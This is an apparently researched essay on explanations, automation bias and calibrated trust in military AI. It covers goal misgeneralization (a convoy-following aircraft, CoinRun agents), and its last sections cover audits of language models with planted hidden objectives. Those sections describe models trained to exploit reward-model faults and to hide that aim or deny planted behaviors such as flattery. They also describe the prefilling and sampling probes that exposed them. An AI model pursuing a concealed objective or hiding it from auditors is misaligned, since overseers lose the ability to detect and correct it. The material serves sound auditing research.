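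The researchers also tried to design explanations that discourage blind agreement. When the AI's confidence was low, the display also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 percent of participants who saw human-picked highlights of this kind found the AI useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

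*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and teams tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments used many kinds of explanation, so a particular kind may still help with a particular task, but a defense program can't assume a benefit just because its system gives explanations.

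### Making people think first

The third apartment experiment suggests another remedy. People estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that a model would help them, and those who then saw the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the first two experiments.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea by comparing ordinary explanations with three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think. One showed the AI's suggestion only if the user clicked for it, and another made the user wait 30 seconds. In the third, users chose an answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. All three also gave the explanation.

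The 199 participants, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, looked at photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options and then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the photographs.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation accepted the wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time. The forcing designs, which made people think first, reduced this to 48 percent and raised correct answers from 8 to 27 percent. People who worked without the AI still did better, getting 49 percent of the same cases right.

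Accuracy over all the photographs was 56 percent with ordinary explanations and 57 percent with the forcing designs. People must therefore have made more mistakes when the AI was right, which offset most of their improvement when it was wrong. A military user might accept that tradeoff if following a wrong answer could kill someone and rejecting a right one would only cause a delay.

The more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to the best design. People who enjoy effortful thinking improved more than others, particularly in choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Intelligence analysts could often write down their own assessment before opening the system's, but the crew of an air-defense battery may not have 30 seconds to wait.

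### Evidence from defense tasks

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. Ventura and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. Explaining recommendations can do little to prevent errors of omission, because when a system fails to detect a missile, for example, there is no recommendation to explain.

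The US Army's main framework for what to show operators is the agent-transparency model, published in 2014 by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory. Its three levels are adapted from a well-known account of how people become aware of a situation. Level 1 is what the agent is doing, including its current goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning, such as the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. If an agent assigns drones to search a harbor, the operator might see that it is sending drone A to the north pier (Level 1), that it chose A because A is closest (Level 2), and that it expects A to arrive in six minutes with fuel to spare (Level 3).

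Mercado and colleagues tested this model in 2016. Participants acted as an operator directing several uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. In three of every eight missions, the agent's best plan was wrong because it had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display included more levels, participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Their trust also rose, but their workload and response times did not.

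This is the strongest result in favor of explanations for operators. It differs from those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Bansal, probably because participants had information the agent had failed to use. If the display listed what the agent had considered, they could see that the commander's latest instruction was missing without having to find a flaw in the agent's reasoning. However, the participants were not serving operators, and a laboratory mission doesn't reproduce the hours of monitoring that Hawley described among Patriot crews.

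Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave some of them advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers respond similarly, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more without teaching them when it fails. However, the researchers didn't control how much participants knew about AI, so some other difference between them might explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the general public, and the study tested advice, not explanations.

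Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations on a security task in an August 2026 study. Each of the 57 participants audited the same 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system had judged 14 of the alerts correctly and 6 incorrectly. All participants had some experience with AI or machine learning, but the study doesn't describe them as serving operators. One group saw only the system's verdict, another could look at explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about the same explanations in ordinary language.

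| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Positive AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Positive self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, and both groups did slightly better than the system alone, which was correct on 70 percent of the alerts. But people who started with the right answer were much less likely to keep it when the system was wrong. With the conversational version, they kept it only 11 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers are easier to accept without looking at the evidence.

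Trust scores would not have shown this, since they averaged 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversation. The comparison calls for caution, because each group had only 19 people and the statistical tests were for a difference anywhere among the three groups. The researchers also deliberately mixed up the system's confidence scores so that participants couldn't use high confidence as a sign that a verdict was right. People might have caught more errors with more informative scores. The task was an audit after the incident, so the results may not carry over to an operator who has to respond during an attack.

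Military studies sometimes assume a link between explanations and calibrated trust without testing it. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate an officer and an AI weighing the civilian harm from a cyberattack on an air-defense network. Trust is a number that starts at 0.40 and changes according to an equation with terms for the AI's performance and the quality of its explanations. Simulated trust rises for about 30 minutes and later collapses because the situation is so uncertain. The simulation can show planners what follows from the equations, but no people took part, so it provides no evidence that a real officer's trust would behave this way.

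### Telling people where the system fails

Designers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tried this in a May 2026 medical study of 418 members of the British public, which involved no operators or military task. Participants saw 15 photographs of moles and other skin marks, each with an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that result was, and a heat map.

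Five groups received different introductions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result, even though the skin was the same. Compared with the introduction that gave the least information, this warning affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. For trust ratings, this effect appeared on only three of the six performance measures. The warning had no clear effect on a general trust questionnaire at the end, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on ratings of individual cases.

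Which photographs people saw accounted on average for about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introductions added about 3 percent. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The researchers never told participants which results were wrong, whereas soldiers in good training would find out. Participants rated the results but did not accept or reject them, so the study doesn't show whether a warning changes reliance.

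### How often anyone tests the benefit

Developers often present explanations as a benefit to users without checking that users benefit. CSET's 2025 review *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, by Mina Narayanan and colleagues, examined how researchers evaluate their claims about explanations in recommendation systems. It found that researchers strongly favored tests of correctness (whether a system works as its designers specified) over tests of effectiveness (whether it does what it should for people in practice). The review covered software that recommends items to users, so it doesn't measure how often defense contractors test their explanations. But a program office that buys a system on the strength of such research can easily mistake evidence of correctness for evidence of effectiveness.

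Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis with similar findings by Robert Hoffman, a psychologist who studies explanation. The analysis started with 165 articles on explainable AI and kept only those that met strict criteria, such as including machine-generated explanations, which left 34 systems. Most of the 34 gave shallow explanations. Explanations in which the user and the system adapt to each other helped people most but were used least. DARPA's program did far more testing than was usual, with thousands of people in its user studies.

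### When an explanation is worth checking

The conflicting results make more sense if people decide how much effort to spend. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that a person given an AI's answer can accept it, do the task without help, or check the answer, perhaps using an explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as the task itself. For example, a person answering a question about a passage might as well do it without the AI if checking the explanation requires reading the passage anyway.

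In the experiment, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

In the small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the highlighted path as without it. In the large mazes, the path reduced overreliance. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. Other experiments in the series supported this account. Overreliance was higher when the path came as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to check, and lower when people could earn more for a correct answer.

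The mazes were unusually favorable to explanations. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so a person can verify the answer by checking the path carefully. This works even if the explanation isn't faithful, as when the AI guesses the exit and draws the path afterward. Most explanations of neural networks don't provide this kind of proof. A heat map that highlights a vehicle, for example, doesn't show that the vehicle is a missile launcher. To find out, the operator has to study the image and identify the vehicle, which is the task the system was supposed to help with.

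Some military tasks do resemble the mazes. If a system plans a supply route over ten bridges and lists each bridge's weight limit, an officer can compare the limits with the weight of the trucks in a few minutes, while planning another route might take an hour. Mercado's participants could likewise compare a plan with an order they had just read. Designers can look for evidence that the operator can check against a source other than the system. But an air-defense crew with ten seconds to decide can't use evidence that takes a minute to check, even if identifying the aircraft themselves would take much longer.

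## Can an operator with well-calibrated trust still be wrong about the system's objective?

An operator's trust can only be calibrated to conditions in which someone has measured how often the system succeeds. Two learned objectives can produce the same behavior in all of those conditions and different behavior elsewhere. An operator may therefore trust a system exactly as much as its record justifies and still be wrong about the system's objective.

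### Five hundred missions on one road

Suppose the convoy has used the same paved road on every mission so far. Hypothesis A is that the aircraft follows the convoy, and hypothesis B is that it follows the road. The designers have said they built the aircraft to follow convoys, which Lee and See call its purpose. The operator therefore starts out 90 percent sure of A and gives B the other 10 percent.

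While the convoy stays on the road, both hypotheses predict success on 95 percent of missions. The other 5 percent fail because of cloud or a lost radio link, whatever the aircraft is pursuing. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each result on the operator's belief:

odds on A afterward = odds on A before × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)

The odds in favor of A start at 9 to 1. A success multiplies them by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so after 500 successes the operator is still 90 percent sure of A. Failures don't change the odds either, because they are equally likely under both hypotheses. A second operator who started undecided would still be at 50 percent. Yet both now have very good reason to trust the aircraft to succeed 95 percent of the time on this road.

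Then the convoy turns off onto a dirt track. The aircraft has a 95 percent chance of following the convoy if A is true and a 5 percent chance if B is true.

| What the operator sees | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Belief in A afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success on the paved road | 95% | 95% | 90% (no change) |
| The convoy turns off and the aircraft follows it | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |
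| The convoy turns off and the aircraft stays on the road | 5% | 95% | 32% |

The operator learns more about the objective from this one turn than from the 500 missions before it. If the aircraft stays on the road, the operator's belief in A doesn't fall to zero, because an aircraft that follows convoys also loses them sometimes. A second such failure would lower that belief to 2.4 percent, provided the two failures had independent causes.

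The success rate barely reflects any of this. At 95 percent, 500 successes take about 526 flights, so the rate is 95.1 percent before the turn and 94.9 percent after a failure there. An operator who matches trust to that rate would trust the system almost as much as before, which would be correct for the next mission on the paved road.

Finer calibration would help only a little. Lee and See want trust to distinguish between conditions, so the operator might hold a separate level of trust for missions off the road. But until the convoy first leaves the road, the operator has no such missions to check that trust against. The operator's best estimate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86 percent, which depends on an initial 90 percent taken from the designers' description, not from any flight. If B is true, the real figure is 5 percent. Even after many missions off the road, the overall success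 rate can hide the problem. If the convoy leaves the road on one mission in a hundred, an aircraft that follows the road will still succeed 94.1 percent of the time.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for tests like the turn. These are levels of a simulated environment in which the true goal and a proxy goal require different behavior. The agents it studied performed capably on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the agents that did badly by the true goal still earned points by the proxy goal, which the researchers had never used in training. A record of only non-distinguishing missions, however long, cannot show which goal a system has learned.

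### What an explanation of a routine mission could add

Explanations are also evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to them too. An explanation of a mission on the paved road can help distinguish A from B only if it is more likely under one than the other.

The operator would expect a heat map to highlight the trucks if the aircraft is following the convoy, but a network that follows the road may also respond to trucks, because a line of vehicles is a good sign of where the road is. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of convoy-following networks and 60 percent of road-following networks would produce such a map. The map then raises the operator's belief that the network follows the convoy from 90 to 92.3 percent. Maps from another 500 flights would add very little, because a network that uses trucks to find the road will highlight them every time.

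A reward decomposition would not distinguish the two kinds of aircraft either, because its bars would show a high expected "convoy in frame" reward for both as long as the trucks stay on the road. A written reason such as "turning left to keep the convoy in view" would also be true of both.

An explanation of a routine mission can reveal the wrong objective if the network ignores the trucks altogether. A faithful heat map that highlighted the edges of the road and left the trucks dark would give the operator strong evidence for B. But the operator will probably see a reassuring explanation, with the trucks lit up, whichever objective the system has. To rule out B, someone needs to know what the aircraft would do on a mission that hasn't happened yet, in which the trucks and the road are in different places.

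### Rewards that behavior cannot tell apart

Researchers have studied the same difficulty mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. They developed it mainly to learn what people want by watching them, but an evaluator who watches an aircraft to find out what it is pursuing makes the same kind of inference. Behavior can fail to identify a reward for several reasons, some much more worrying than others.

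A harmless kind of ambiguity comes from reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide an agent's training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that designers can do this without changing the best way to act if the new reward has this form:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and ends up in situation *s′*. Φ assigns each situation a number, called its potential, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

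Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that Φ is 10 at one bridge and 0 everywhere else. An aircraft that flies to the bridge gains an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. When it leaves, its extra reward is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 points, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so a route over the bridge is worth the same as before. Along any route, all the extra terms cancel except −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every route that starts there.

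An evaluator who watches an optimal aircraft therefore can't tell whether its reward function includes a 9-point bonus for reaching the bridge, but doesn't need to. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), shaping of this form is the only kind of added reward that leaves the best actions unchanged however the environment responds to them. Two aircraft whose rewards differ only in this way would do the same thing when the convoy turned off, as long as both acted optimally and used the same discount. This doesn't hold for an aircraft rewarded for following the convoy and one rewarded for following the road, because their rewards differ by more than a shaping term.

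The convoy problem is closer to one that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyze in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which reward functions remain possible when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind from one environment. If the data are the paths of an optimal agent, the observer learns what the agent does in the situations it visits. For all other situations, the reward can be almost anything, provided it isn't high enough that an optimal agent would have gone there. The trucks have never left the paved road, so the data don't determine the reward for following them onto open ground. Flying more missions on the same road can't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

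Skalse and colleagues also show that a modest change in the environment can be enough to make rewards that fit the same behavior assign different values to an action. Suppose that in simulation a certain turn leaves the aircraft east of the convoy half the time and west of it half the time. The turn is worth 1 on average if the reward is 1 for either position, and also if it is 10 for east and −8 for west, so an optimal agent would behave identically under both rewards. If the wind on the real mission always pushes the aircraft east, the turn is worth 1 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Their theorem generalizes this example to show that wherever the environment responds differently from the one in which the observer collected the data, rewards that fit those data perfectly can assign any value to an action. The result depends on rewards that vary with where an action leads,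 as these do.

Skalse and colleagues also show that most of this ambiguity is harmless in an unchanged environment, because the rewards that fit the data lead to the same actions. This is a formal counterpart of the operator's justified trust on the paved road. Data from several different environments reduce the ambiguity. They assume a small, fully observable world and an agent that acts exactly as the observer supposes, but acknowledge that people rarely act that way.

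In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent acts well. They treat behavior as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, competently or not. If the planner is unknown, any reward function is compatible with any behavior. An aircraft that stays over a road might be trying to follow the road and succeeding, trying to follow convoys and doing it badly, or trying to avoid the road and failing every time.

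Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't rule out the last of these, absurd as it sounds. For any sensible combination of planner and reward, there is another with the opposite reward and a planner that acts against its reward, and the program needed to describe it is barely longer. Some useless accounts are simpler still, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent happens to do. No further test could settle the matter, because they assume the observer already knows exactly how the agent would act in every situation. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring length.

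They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from behavior. They were considering people, and an evaluator of a trained aircraft is in a better position. The evaluator may know the reward function used in training and the situations that training covered, and can examine the network's internal workings. An operator who sees only flights and explanations of them usually has none of this.

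### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to study how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left, with obstacles and moving enemies between it and a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A computer generates each level separately, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

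Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, and the agent remained good at the game, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had been the same thing on every training level.

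Related experiments had similar results. An agent trained in mazes where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, although nothing in its training had made color more important than shape. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and when the proportions were reversed, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Picking up keys had only been a useful step toward the reward, which suggests that a wrong objective doesn't have to match the right one perfectly in training for an agent to learn it.

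Varied training made the agents more likely to learn the intended goal. Koch and colleagues trained additional CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly on 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In the convoy example, the equivalent would be sending the simulated trucks off the road in some of the training flights.

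### Could an explanation have shown which goal the agent had?

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a CoinRun agent in detail a year before that experiment, so it shows what explanations revealed before anyone moved the coin. The agent's network outputs a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. In this game, that estimate is roughly the chance of completing the level. The researchers applied integrated gradients to a layer inside the network to show how objects affected the estimate. Their display marked coins as raising it and enemies and buzzsaws as lowering it.

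The study was unusually careful for its kind. To check that the display was faithful, the researchers edited the network to make it blind to buzzsaws. Collisions with buzzsaws then ended 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent, while other failures hardly changed. The researchers also found that the network's value estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent because it had misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. A reader would likely conclude from this that the agent was trying to get the coin.

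However, Koch's team later ran the same published network on levels with the coin moved, and it also ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it happened to run into the coin. The display may well have shown the value function accurately, but it could not establish the network's goal, for reasons Hilton and colleagues partly anticipated. Every ordinary level ended with both a coin and a long wall. They point out that if the value should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 percent for the coin and 1 percent for the wall, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. Both give the same total on these levels.

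The other reason is that an agent's value function and its policy can learn different things. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined their agent's value function on 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached one. The value function had learned to favor the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin. An evaluator who explained only the value function could have found that it favored the wall and still been wrong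 about what the agent would do.

Koch and colleagues made heat maps of the value function on ordinary levels, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. An evaluator who noticed this might have thought of the second hypothesis. But the researchers say the maps alone couldn't show whether the coin also mattered; someone had to change the level to find out.

Hilton's editing method might have provided another test, though the researchers applied it to hazards, not coins. If a network blinded to coins still ran to the end, this would suggest it didn't need the coin as a target. But the method left the network with some other way of detecting buzzsaws, because buzzsaws ended 32.20 percent of levels when the researchers made them truly invisible. An evaluator would have to rule out a leftover coin detector too, so moving the coin is a much easier test.

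### Systems with no objective to speak of

One objection is that much military AI doesn't pursue anything. A classifier that labels a photograph "missile launcher" isn't trying to achieve anything, so it can seem odd to ask what its objective is.

Koch and colleagues would agree that not every network has an objective. For them, a system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. In the later version of their paper, they test a way to measure this proposed by Laurent Orseau and others. The method estimates the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent heading for a particular square, rather than from a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. That probability was 0.9999 for simulated paths toward the place where a goal used to be, the same as for paths that always led to the true goal. It was 0.07 for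 paths that mostly wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The method can therefore detect that a system has a goal, even the wrong one, but the researchers say that it quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

The reply is right for a classifier that labels one image at a time and leaves the decision to a person, but it is much weaker for a system that acts repeatedly on its own outputs. If the same classifier helps an aircraft choose where to fly next, its mistakes can accumulate and steer the aircraft consistently toward the wrong thing.

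Koch and colleagues argue that a system that capably pursues the wrong objective is potentially more dangerous than an incompetent one, which can only cause accidents. The Patriot shootdowns show how serious accidents can be, so a commander has reason to worry about both. But a drop in the success rate is more likely to reveal incompetence than a wrong objective that rarely makes a difference.

### Predicting behavior without naming a goal

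A commander might also say that objectives do not matter if somebody can predict where the aircraft will fly. This is a good argument. The difference between A and B matters only because they predict different flights. The puzzle that Armstrong and Mindermann describe also becomes less pressing, because an aircraft that is bad at following convoys and one that is good at following roads are equally useless to the commander if they would fly the same route in every situation.

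But the commander also needs predictions for situations the record doesn't cover, and the success rate can't supply them. A hypothesis about the system's objective is one of the few ways to predict the next mission from those already flown. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how far one can predict an agent's behavior in unfamiliar conditions from its training history and its behavior in familiar ones. The experiments use a deliberately simple environment and agents trained to pursue one goal object, or two in succession. If researchers were still working on the question at this scale in May 2026, a program office shouldn't assume that anyone can answer it for an aircraft.

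The right repair also depends on the objective. If the aircraft stays on the road because its cameras don't pick out dusty trucks against sand, more training images of dusty trucks would probably fix the problem. Those images wouldn't help an aircraft that sees the trucks clearly but follows the road anyway. An evaluator could tell which repair is needed by having the convoy turn onto another paved road, because the two aircraft would behave differently there.

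### Explanations that say what would change the output

Explanations that describe alternatives pose the most serious challenge to the argument. An explanation of a routine mission might be, "The aircraft turned left because the convoy did, and it would have gone straight on if the convoy had." If it is faithful, this explanation separates A from B. LIME relies on such comparisons, so an evaluator could use it to test whether removing the trucks from the image changes the aircraft's steering.

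*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example of a model that people can read directly. The method, SYMPOL, trains an agent in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal that was always in the top right corner, with lava always in the same place, and it solved the task consistently. Anyone who read the tree could see that the agent had learned only to avoid lava and keep an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall. Tests with random goal and lava positions confirmed the problem. When the researchers added varied environments to the training, the agent solved them and its tree was still readable.

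So explanations can sometimes reveal what a system has learned to pursue. This one did because it covered every situation the agent could meet, including those outside its training, whereas a heat map covers only one image. A deep network offers no overview like the tree's, and nobody has shown that a tree small enough to read could fly an aircraft from camera images.

An explanation that describes a single alternative has to describe the right one. "It would have gone straight on if the trucks had been absent" leaves open what the system would do if the trucks were present on a dirt track. The description also has to be true of the network, which can be checked by examining the network's workings or running the alternative. Running the alternative is a distinguishing test, and the explanation helps by suggesting which test to run. Both checks are work for an evaluator rather than an operator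 in the middle of a mission.

### Odd cases that only operators see

Because operators fly the real missions, they will eventually see events that an evaluator may never think of, such as a convoy taking a dirt track. In the calculation above, an event in service, not a laboratory test, cut belief in A from 90 to 32 percent, so a sensible program would collect such events.

The operator is unlikely to learn anything from the event without having the second hypothesis in mind. Someone who has always assumed that the aircraft follows the convoy will probably blame dust or a weak signal and count the failure as one more of the 5 percent. Well-calibrated trust makes this more likely, because the operator has learned to expect occasional failures and not to overreact to them. Explanations may have the same effect if every earlier one highlighted the trucks. Several operators might each see one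 such failure in a year and never discuss it with each other.

The first case that distinguishes between the possible objectives may also be the one that matters most. If the convoy leaves the paved road because of an ambush ahead, the aircraft will be watching an empty road when the trucks need its help.

Records of odd cases can still help people with more time, even if nobody has scored them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had moved, although it received no reward information there. Video of the aircraft ignoring a turn could help developers in a similar way. It could also prompt an evaluator to send a simulated convoy down every side road on the map, with the trucks leaving the pavement each time.

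## Which methods have uncovered a hidden objective, and what did they need?

An evaluator who sends a simulated convoy down every side road already suspects that the aircraft follows the road. Often nobody has a suspicion to test, and the evaluator must first look for one. Since 2025, researchers have practiced this search on language models in which colleagues had planted an objective or behavior, so that they could check their answers afterward. Several searches succeeded, but most took hours or days and often required more access than an operator has.

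### Planting an objective

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system meant to score responses as people would. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to exploit faults in such scoring. They made up 52 faults, including that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained the model on documents that presented all 52 faults as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

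The researchers used the other five faults to check what they had planted. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to exploit any other faults. This model also exploited faults that it had encountered only in descriptions, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores from reward models in general. This was a distinguishing test, like moving the coin in CoinRun. The result is evidence of an objective in the behavioral sense, but not in the stricter sense that Hubinger and colleagues use.

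At this stage the model's responses readily revealed that it was aiming for high scores. To make the search harder, the researchers trained it never to reveal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such disclosures.

### Four teams search for it

Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training. The teams had different levels of access to the model and to a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause.

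Asking the model for its reasons helped little. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks why a sushi recipe contains chocolate gets a vague answer about depth of flavor.

The teams learned more from behavioral probing, which means giving the model unusual inputs and studying its responses. They cataloged its odd answers and asked it to rate its own character, and its rating for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. They also tried prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. When those words looked like a private note about what not to mention, the continuation sometimes mentioned reward models.

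Three of the four teams found the objective, after discovering a small set of training documents about the 52 faults. Once a team had these, it could read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fourth team failed. Anthropic had denied it access to the training data, so it had no documents to search. With only four teams, this is limited evidence of how much each kind of access matters. Anthropic also points out that in a real case there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong.

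### What sparse autoencoders added

The fastest team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes, who used a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a network's internal activity into parts that people can name. At each word, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of fixed patterns, called features:

activity ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

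Each *d* is a pattern and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. There may be many thousands of patterns, but the autoencoder's training pushes most of the *f* values to zero for any one word, so researchers have only a few to inspect. They name a pattern by reading the passages where it is strongest, so the name is their interpretation.

The winning researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic first took this as a sign that the tool had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. Anthropic then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same sentence as the query, the search found the same kind of documents just as well, without anyone looking inside the model.

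The autoencoder did better than semantic search on the chocolate omelette. A semantic search with the recipe as the query finds only more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for faults in reward models were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features on and off and established that these caused the model to add the chocolate. The heat maps discussed earlier can't reveal this cause, because it wasn't in the user's request. But Anthropic says its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

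### Handing the search to AI agents

A human team can play this game only once, because afterward it knows the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can run them repeatedly and measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports on three such agents.

One agent investigates a model with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game from the Marks study 13 percent of the time. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

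Another agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. This is an easier problem because the researcher already suspects a particular behavior. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review its many transcripts. Anthropic used it in the alignment assessment of its Claude 4 models, which appears in the system card, the document published with their release.

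*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. The behaviors ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess to the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger kind of training, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

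An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's message instead of its own | 53.2% |
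| Prefilling: the model continues an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require looking inside the model, but they achieved these rates only when a helper model wrote many varied inputs for them. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the tools were no better than chat. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, worked well on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. These models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent its clue.

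Tools that examine a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, helped on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

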